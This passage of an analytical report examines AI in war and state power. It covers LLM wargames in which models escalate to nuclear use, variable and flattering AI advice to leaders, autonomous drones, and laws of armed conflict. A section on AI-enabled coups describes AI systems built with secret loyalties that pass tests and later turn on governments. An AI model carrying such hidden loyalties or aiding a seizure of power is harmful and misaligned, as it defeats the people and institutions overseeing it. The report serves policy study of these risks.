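Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

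Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 in one of the games it lost. In its written assessment, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines and the games without, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The deadline alone may therefore not explain why a cautious model became reckless. Two of the deadline crises might well have led a human player to use nuclear weapons too. In one, Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, he told them that defeat meant the end of their country's independence and that they had to consider all options.

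A race for mineral deposits is a better test of the deadline's effect, because it had a limit of 15 turns but didn't threaten either country's survival. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games of this scenario. But Payne had also told the players that whoever held more territory on the last turn would win everything. He could isolate the effect of time by running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

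The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, generally in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got no peace agreement in return. The simulation reduced both sides' forces after each battle, but civilian deaths had no effect on who won. Under these rules, it is not very surprising that the models never made a concession. Without people playing the same game for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules.

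### How well did the models predict their opponents?

A government seeking advice may find the models' forecasts more relevant than their moves. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Payne calls predictions within this margin exact, but the margin is wide. Limited economic sanctions score 20 and artillery exchanges with limited air strikes score 60, so a model that predicted the first would be counted as correct if the opponent chose the second. Between 6% and 11% of forecasts, depending on the model, underestimated the opponent's move by at least 200 points. The opponents were also language models, so these figures don't measure how well AI can predict a human leader.

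The games also offer some evidence on whether AI can calm a crisis. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and it chose a less aggressive action. In another, it described a dangerous spiral just as clearly but then launched several tactical nuclear strikes because it judged that backing down would look weak. Claude was unreliable as the leader of a country, but it might have done better as an adviser, since a president could read its warning about the spiral and ignore the recommendation that followed.

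### Eight models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what actions language models would recommend to real countries. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells language models for military use. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

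In the escalation scenarios, each model had five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were more common. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE, the most restrained model, to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the results do not follow a clear pattern by country of origin.

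The country being advised made a large difference. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear option an average of 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The gap could come from prejudice in the training data or reflect real differences in strategy. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models by at most eight percentage points.

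The same kind of software recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time here but used nuclear weapons in nearly every one of Payne's games, partly because this study counts individual recommendations and Payne's counts whole games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, about half of Payne's figure. His scoring, his scenarios and the models' reactions to each other's moves probably explain much of the rest.

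The benchmark's most important result for governments may be how often a model changed its answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wants support for a policy could ask the same question repeatedly and show the president only the answer that supports it. If a model recommends a threat of force one time in five, an official who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

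Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a good adviser would offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers to questions about escalation. Across all topics, many of the alternatives the models proposed combined several listed options or attached conditions to one.

### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes the advice a model gives. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the final round of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. In one version, Alpha was certain to win even without launching. Each model answered every version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

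When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it did so in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese runs. The Japanese answers often mentioned moral duty and human lives, which the prompt did not. Five of the nine models recommended a launch most of the time in every language.

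Touchent also told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Claude recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The prompt was otherwise the same, so a difference in translation cannot explain the drop. But the instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate, which had been 40% on the same question without it. An adviser whose recommendation depends this much on one sentence about language would be hard to rely on.

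The study's design limits how far these figures apply to real advice. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians. He presented the decision as a move in a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. An official who asked directly might therefore have received no recommendation.

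GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups.

| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power | Many turns against an opponent with nuclear weapons | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% of games; never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real nuclear-armed state | One question with five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
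| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | One move against an opponent that could not retaliate | Recommended a launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

The benchmark and the board game could support opposite descriptions of GPT-5.2, as restrained or reckless, but neither description would help a government much. It would need to test the exact system its officials use, with their documents, instructions and typical questions, and repeat the tests after every update because a newer model may behave differently. Payne expected companies to replace the three models he studied soon.

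### From a model's answer to a leader's choice

Even a realistic test of a model would leave out the people who use its advice. In Payne's games, the country did whatever the model chose. In a government, an analyst would probably read the answer first, a department might rewrite it, and other officials could object before it reached the president.

The effect on war therefore depends on how often AI advice changes leaders' decisions. Suppose a system recommends force in 30 of 100 crises in which a leader would have held back. If the leader follows one in ten of those recommendations, there are three additional wars, and if the leader follows half, there are 15. None of the simulations measures this rate, and it could vary greatly between leaders. Trump attacked Iran despite his advisers' doubts about regime change, and similar advice from an AI system might have had no more influence.

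Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped write both of the 2024 studies, argues in an opinion article that leaders may be more receptive to software that agrees with them. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she describes a wargame in which human players faced a nuclear crisis with no good way out. She offered them a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and warned them that its effects were uncertain. Players tended to overlook the warning, especially if they knew little about nuclear strategy, and their overconfidence made attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces more likely. The wargame was about a weapon, so it is only indirect evidence on advice, but a leader looking for a way out of a crisis might treat an optimistic AI forecast the same way.

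Schneider expects the problem to be worse in authoritarian states, whose leaders often distrust their generals and may prefer a machine they consider loyal. Such a system would probably flatter them. No direct evidence supports this argument, and elected leaders can also surround themselves with people who agree with them.

AI advice should be compared with the human advice it would replace or supplement. Britain and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after human analysts wrongly concluded that it had weapons of mass destruction. A system that made such mistakes less often would be an improvement even if it sometimes recommended force too readily. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts, but Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not. In future research, Jensen and colleagues want to ask experts the same questions and study whether the models' tendencies change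 human decisions.

### Measuring an adviser's influence

An experiment could directly measure how AI advice influences this decision. Researchers would recruit former ministers, officials and senior officers and divide them at random into small teams that act as cabinets. Every team would receive the same intelligence about a crisis, then record a preliminary decision and an estimate of how likely the opponent is to attack. Some teams would then get no advice, while others would get a memo that leaned towards force, one that leaned towards restraint, or one that described the crisis from the opponent's side. All the teams would then discuss the crisis and make a final decision.

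A language model would write all the memos, but the researchers would tell half of the teams that a human analyst had written them. If both halves changed their minds equally often, the memos' content would explain the changes. If the teams that knew an AI had written the memos changed their minds more or less often than the others, the difference would measure their trust in the AI. Teams without a memo would show how often people change their minds after discussion alone.

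The researchers should also decide in advance what the opponent intends. In half of the crises, the opponent would be preparing an attack, and in the other half it would only be defending itself. The researchers could then count unnecessary wars separately from attacks that a team failed to anticipate. Otherwise, an adviser that made every team more peaceful would look like a success even if it left half of them unprepared for an attack.

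The main obstacle is the number of participants. If 30% of teams chose force without advice and 50% did so after a memo that favoured it, the researchers would need about 93 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the memo raised the share only to 40%, they would need about 356. Four groups of 93 four-person teams would require almost 1,500 people with experience of government. To recruit fewer officials, the researchers could give individuals several crises each, or test students first and then check the results with a smaller group of officials.

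Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. The West Point study compared advice from an AI and a human analyst, but the task was identifying aircraft. Colin Holbrook and colleagues found in 2024 that members of the public were too ready to trust AI recommendations about whether to kill. Neither experiment involved a decision to go to war or a group that could argue about the advice.

A wargame that lasts an afternoon would also miss the effect of experience with the system. Officials may follow a system much more readily after a year of good advice than on the day they first see it. To measure this, researchers could bring the same teams back every month, give them accurate advice so that they build up trust, and then give them one wrong forecast.

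## What happens if leaders need fewer people to wage war?

A leader needs thousands of people to wage a war, and any of them can obstruct it. Soldiers can refuse to fire. Officials can delay an order, resign, or leak documents, as the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 when he gave a newspaper a secret history of the Vietnam War. If machines did more of the work, a leader would need to persuade fewer people.

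The number of people involved matters most for keeping a plan secret. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 people and under 10% with ten. By contrast, one refusal is usually not enough to stop an operation, because a commander can replace the unwilling soldier. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders removed him, and the army advanced under other officers. Stopping an operation takes either many people refusing together or a refusal by someone the leader cannot replace in time.

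Casualties also limit leaders by reducing public support for a war. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. If that pattern held today, a president who replaced nine in ten of the soldiers at risk with machines would lose about 15 points less support. But casualties accumulate as a war goes on, so some of the decline may have been weariness. This limit on leaders is hard to defend for its own sake, because saving soldiers' lives is the best reason to automate.

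### The duty to disobey

American service members must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. After US soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders. Military courts held that this was no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the orders were unlawful. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, has a similar rule and treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as plainly unlawful.

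The duty to refuse criminal orders does not extend to orders that are bad decisions. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he considered the war illegal, and the military judge would not let him argue that it was. His trial ended without a verdict, and the Army later discharged him. The duty also depends on what a person knows. The officers who read that the Minab school was a naval facility had no visibly unlawful order to refuse. A soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can go to prison.

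Even mentioning the duty to refuse illegal orders can be politically risky. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a November 2025 video that they could refuse such orders, Trump called the video seditious. The Pentagon began investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

### Moscow and Seoul

On 19 August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, sent tanks into Moscow while they held President Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from its parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered outside. The KGB's Alpha unit was supposed to lead an assault on the second night. Its officers saw the crowd, expected a massacre and refused to attack. Several army generals also held back, and the next morning the defence minister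 ordered the troops to leave.

Some of this account comes from officers who, once Yeltsin had won, had good reason to describe hesitation as refusal. The plotters were also indecisive, and it is unclear how firmly they ordered the assault. But they had enough tanks to take the building and could not get anyone to do it.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it by a vote. An officer at the command responsible for Seoul's airspace held up their helicopters for around 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flight. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not done so. Yoon disputed this. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had got inside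 and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote partly because soldiers and police were reluctant to act.

The events in Seoul are the more worrying precedent for automation. An obedient machine force there would only have had to arrive 40 minutes earlier and keep some doors shut, whereas in Moscow it would have had to fight its way through a huge crowd.

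### The invasion of Ukraine

In both capitals, troops were ordered to act against fellow citizens and had reason to doubt that the people giving the orders would still be in power a week later. Soldiers fighting a war abroad rarely have either reason to refuse. Three days before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin had his senior officials state on television, one by one, whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. The head of foreign intelligence stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. He then said he supported it, as did everyone else. Many officials reportedly did not know that a full invasion was coming, and few prominent ones resigned after it began. By mid-2025 the British government estimated Russia's dead and wounded at more than a million.

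The need for soldiers limited how Putin fought in Ukraine. He waited seven months before calling up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of people then left Russia. The government then relied on large signing bonuses and on recruiting prisoners. It still found the men, so its dependence on people made the war more expensive but didn't prevent it. In a milder but similar case in Washington in February 2026, Vance called the attack on Iran a bad idea and then supported it.

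### Whose support does a leader need?

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, describes more exactly whom a leader depends on. Its selectorate theory defines the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the members of that group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A democratic leader may need millions of voters and can afford to please that many only with policies that benefit nearly everyone, while a dictator may need only a few hundred generals and party officials and can pay them individually.

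A simplified example shows why such people stay loyal. Suppose a government has $100 million to hand out and the leader needs ten supporters. A challenger promises to divide the whole sum among ten supporters, but he may not choose everyone who defects to him. If he can choose from 1,000 people, a defector has a 1% chance of receiving $10 million, worth $100,000 on average. The leader can then keep all ten supporters for just over $1 million and do as he likes with the rest. If the challenger can choose from only 20 people, a defector's chance is one in two, and the leader must pay his supporters about $50 million in total to keep them loyal.

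The theory helps show whom automation would weaken, although it was not written with AI in mind. A dictator's conscripts are usually outside the winning coalition, while the officers who could overthrow him are inside it. If machines replaced those officers' units, he would have fewer supporters to reward. In a democracy, a leader with an automated army would still need voters to win the next election, unless he used the army to cancel it.

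### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start with coups that involve no AI, as does Filan's interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Coup leaders need some troops to act and the rest to stand aside, so they have to win over many people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, coup leaders could do without most of these people. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen.

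A head of state or senior commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Troops in an ordinary army divide their loyalty among their commander, the constitution, their comrades and their families, whereas AI systems would have only the loyalties their makers built into them. He would not need to replace everyone, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

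The people who build an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty to themselves. A military robot with such a loyalty could pass every security test and then turn on the government months after the army deployed it. An AI system with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to later systems that it helped build.

A few people at an AI company or in a government could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could run many copies at once to plan strategy, break into computers, influence public opinion and design weapons. This would let them conspire with the equivalent of thousands of experts, without the risk that any of those experts would leak the plan.

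These routes can overlap. An elected leader might exaggerate an emergency, use AI to replace officials who object, and only then turn to force. The authors think this could happen even in established democracies. Their argument depends on AI being more broadly capable than people, and they don't estimate how likely the danger is.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. AI developers should write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, test their systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable models. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An army with three suppliers would be harder to subvert, because plotters would need to corrupt or get past all three.

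Testing for secret loyalties is probably the weakest of these measures at present. A tester has to guess the trigger for the hidden behaviour, and the builder has good reason to choose one that would not come up in a test. Separate suppliers and shared access do not depend on finding the hidden behaviour, but they cost more, and governments have their own reasons to keep military AI secret.

A leader also has a selfish reason not to replace everyone with AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the work, argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. The risk that the AI could turn out to have its own goals, with nobody left to stop it, might deter a careful plotter but not a desperate one.

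### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The clearest sign of American plans to use more machines is the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), which Hegseth announced at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September 2026. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), it is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap systems alongside expensive weapons. Each service will have its own component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

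The command does not exist yet. Hegseth's memo set up Project Agincourt, which is due to establish it by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review, the president can create a combatant command on his own authority if he tells Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and buying powers, which may require a new law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill includes a similar command with narrower powers. The Pentagon plans to choose a nominee by early January, according to a timetable it published on 3 December. However, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the defence bill as shaky.

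None of these plans says that the military will need fewer people. Hegseth promised new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. The Army's instructions of 1 October expand its robotics careers and call for autonomous artillery, supply boats and systems for breaching obstacles by fiscal year 2028. Breaching is among the most dangerous jobs in a ground war, so using machines for it could save many lives. The machines would also take over work in which a frightened or unwilling crew can halt an attack.

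The Army has taken at least one step in the other direction. It returned an experimental drone battalion to ordinary infantry duty, and in September members of both parties asked it to explain why, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push*. The Army's chief technology officer said the battalion had always been temporary and that the Army was not cutting its investment in autonomy.

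Project Agincourt is also likely to give some outsiders more influence, because it brings in engineers and private companies to develop weapons alongside the troops who will use them. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, are among the leaders of a related study of future warfare due in January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

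### Drones without an operator

Drones in Ukraine have reportedly already attacked without an operator. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said his side had tested ten such drones two years earlier. According to HuffPost Greece, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for and attacked targets. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said anything they found in the area would die.

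The evidence that the test drones killed anyone is thin. People later flew ordinary drones over the area, saw what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the test drones had hit them. But the test took place during a counter-attack, so artillery or another drone could have hit them instead. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, and he still makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the claim as unconfirmed. RBC-Ukraine is less careful, writing that the later flights clearly showed the system had worked.

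A Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, and software on board chose the exact point to hit. Investigators found unencrypted code in the wreckage that listed the kinds of object the software could attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the drone's computer was one of its own. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the investigators also took the lack of a remote-control antenna as a sign that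 nobody was steering.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but Nvidia's confirmation is independent. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its way to the station and exploded near people sheltering below. The software did not pick out the three victims, although the headlines could give that impression.

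| Reported attack | What people decided | What the software decided | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | Where and when to send ten drones | What to attack in that area | One manufacturer's account, with no recording |
| Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Which petrol station to attack | The exact point to hit | Wreckage and code, which Ukrainian specialists examined |
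| Ukrainian tests in occupied Crimea, 2026 | To attack fuel stores and military equipment | Not reported | A former defence minister's statement to the New York Times |

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites the first two cases as signs that people are giving up parts of the targeting process. That is fair if the accounts are accurate, but people gave up only a small part. In each case software replaced the pilot for the last minutes of the flight, while other people built the drones, chose the area and launched them. This removed the chance for someone to see a child beside the propane tank and turn away. Ukraine's government officially forbids AI in that last stage, though Kokhanovskyy said it was discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

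RBC-Ukraine reports that two people are meant to run a battery of 64 interceptor drones in his new company's air-defence system, which would cut the crew by 70% to 80%. That would mean the same job now takes about seven to ten people. One of the two would still give the final order to strike. The system was still in development, and the figures don't count the people who build, transport and repair it.

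### Technicians, suppliers and time

One objection to this argument is that automated forces still need mechanics, programmers, and people to supply chips and fresh data, all of whom can refuse too. Even the 20-person targeting cell that Probasco studied depended on outside developers. In 2022 Elon Musk, a supplier with no military rank, stopped a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet by refusing the government's request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea.

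This check works slowly, however. If every technician walked out, stored drones might still fly for days or weeks. The Moscow coup lasted three days and martial law in Seoul about six hours, so such a strike would probably have come too late either time. A war lasting months uses up its drones, and then factories and software updates matter a great deal. Technicians and suppliers are therefore a much better safeguard against a long war than against a coup.

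Companies may also supply a war without knowing it. As Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets. The cheapest versions cost $249. An Nvidia engineer who objected to the invasion could not have kept the part out of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians.

### How often do people refuse?

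The historical record is also much less encouraging than the cases of Moscow and Seoul suggest. In July 1942 the men of a German reserve police battalion had orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. More dropped out during the day, but he estimated that at least 80% of the men assigned to the shooting kept shooting until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

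Most of these men did not refuse, although they could have done so without serious punishment. Relying on human conscience to stop an atrocity therefore means relying on a minority. People also commit crimes that nobody ordered, out of fear or revenge. Machines would not have these motives, so replacing people with them might prevent some war crimes if the orders were lawful.

But the men who dropped out still matter, because a leader who gives a criminal order to people has to find enough who are willing, keep them willing and worry that some will testify later. He would have none of these problems with obedient machines. Human refusal has been an unreliable limit on such orders. It has been strongest when the victims are fellow citizens and the leader's hold on power is in doubt, and machines would probably weaken it most in those situations.

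### Could a machine refuse?

AI systems can also be built to refuse. Several of the language models in Touchent's study would not answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons. A military system could have similar limits, and fear of a superior officer would not cause it to abandon them.

A system that refuses to attack schools would still need accurate information to identify them. It would have approved the attack on Minab if it had relied on the same target file. An enemy who learned the system's rules could also exploit them, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck.

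Copies of one system are also likely to decide alike. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5% chance of refusing an order, about 50 will refuse, and their refusal may persuade others. A thousand copies of the same software, given the same information, would probably all refuse or all obey. A machine army could therefore be a better safeguard than a human one if its rule for refusing orders is good and nobody can change it. But a leader who can order the software's makers to delete the rule has to win over only a few engineers. A system that keeps learning after deployment could also lose the rule without anyone intending it. Homeland Security Newswire makes this point about weapons generally, noting that a certificate describes how a system behaved before it met new conditions.

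Deciding who should define an unlawful order is harder. If the developer does, a private company can overrule an elected government. Developers' limits on military use have already caused disputes. If the defence ministry does, the people most likely to misuse the system write its rules. Legislators and courts have a better claim, but they are slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law, while the troops had to decide what to do in minutes.

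A general instruction to obey the law would not settle such cases. A machine that presumed orders were lawful, as soldiers do, might well have carried out Yoon's orders, because South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law. One that refused whenever the law was disputed would not have fought in Iran, where Trump's lawyers and his critics disagreed about almost every step. Many people would have welcomed that refusal, but it would have taken the decision away from both the president and Congress.

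A legislature could avoid some of this with a few narrow prohibitions that require little judgement. For example, it could forbid armed autonomous systems from entering parliament or a polling station, whoever gives the order, and have an independent body hold the keys needed to change that rule. Such a rule would have covered the central order in Seoul. It would not prevent an unlawful attack abroad, where the machine would have to tell a school from a naval base.

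## What do law and policy require of the people in command?

The law of armed conflict covers every strike that AI helps to plan, and its duties fall on people whether the target came from an informer, a satellite analyst or a list that Maven ranked. No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets, so governments and lawyers argue about how the general rules apply to it and whether armed forces need stricter rules of their own.

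### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules on attacks most fully. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts the main rules as customary law, which binds every state. Armed forces must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

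Under the rule of distinction, a military may attack a building only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building's status therefore changes with its use. A barracks that becomes a school loses its military status, and a school where troops set up a mortar can become a lawful target. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, the protocol requires them to presume that it is not. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. But the presumption applies only when there is doubt, so it would not have helped reviewers at Minab who read only the outdated file.

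The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two. Suppose a strike on a missile launcher would probably kill four civilians in the house next door. A commander might reasonably judge the strike lawful if the launcher is about to fire at a city, and unlawful if it has broken down and is waiting for spare parts. Software can estimate the four deaths, but the value of the launcher depends on the commander's plans and the state of the battle.

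"Those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes planning staff as well as commanders, must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. A pilot who sees children in a playground, for example, must break off the attack. Defenders also have duties, such as keeping military sites away from civilians as far as feasible, but the attacker must obey the law even if the defender neglects these duties.

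Breaking these rules is not always a crime. A state is responsible for unlawful harm by its forces even if nobody had criminal intent. To convict an officer of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove that he did so intentionally, knowingly or, in some courts, recklessly. A superior can also be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to stop them. That rule is hard to apply to software, because a program can't commit a crime, and an officer who honestly relies on its mistaken output may not have committed one either.

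### What can a commander feasibly check?

The United States has joined treaty protocols on mines and incendiary weapons that define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A commander who plans to bomb a fixed building next week can usually wait three hours for a satellite image, but that wait is not feasible when a commander learns that a launcher will fire in four minutes.

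By this standard, AI should often increase the amount of checking that the law requires. Suppose a launcher will leave in 20 minutes and a check takes ten. If analysts need 15 minutes to find the launcher, they have too little time left for the check. If software finds it in two minutes, the check becomes feasible. A commander could still justify striking at once if waiting would lead to deaths, but skipping the check to reach a daily total of targets would be much harder to justify.

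New tools can also make new checks feasible. Several targeting experts hope for software that checks a target against public sites such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to review, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. If a headquarters has such a tool and the check takes seconds, a commander who doesn't use it will struggle to show that he did everything feasible. It is less clear whether the law requires him to acquire the tool.

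A precedent from before military staffs used AI shows how the law treats bad data. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But it recommended against prosecuting the aircrew or their senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information.

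Commanders who relied on a faulty AI product could make the same defence, and it would often succeed. It would be much weaker if they knew the product was unreliable or had ignored warnings about its data. The committee's first point also puts some responsibility on the people who set up the system, so a general who decides to have software check a thousand files has to find out whether it can do that.

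### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

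Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American diplomats told the UN's weapons talks in 2018 that it was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They also said that human judgement did not have to mean manual control of the weapon. On this reading, a captain exercises judgement when she decides to switch on her ship's missile defences, even though nobody approves each shot. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which they regard as a stronger safeguard, but governments have not agreed on a definition of that either.

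The directive requires three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. Cyber weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised defences that protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military urgently needs the weapon. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did not contain that phrase.

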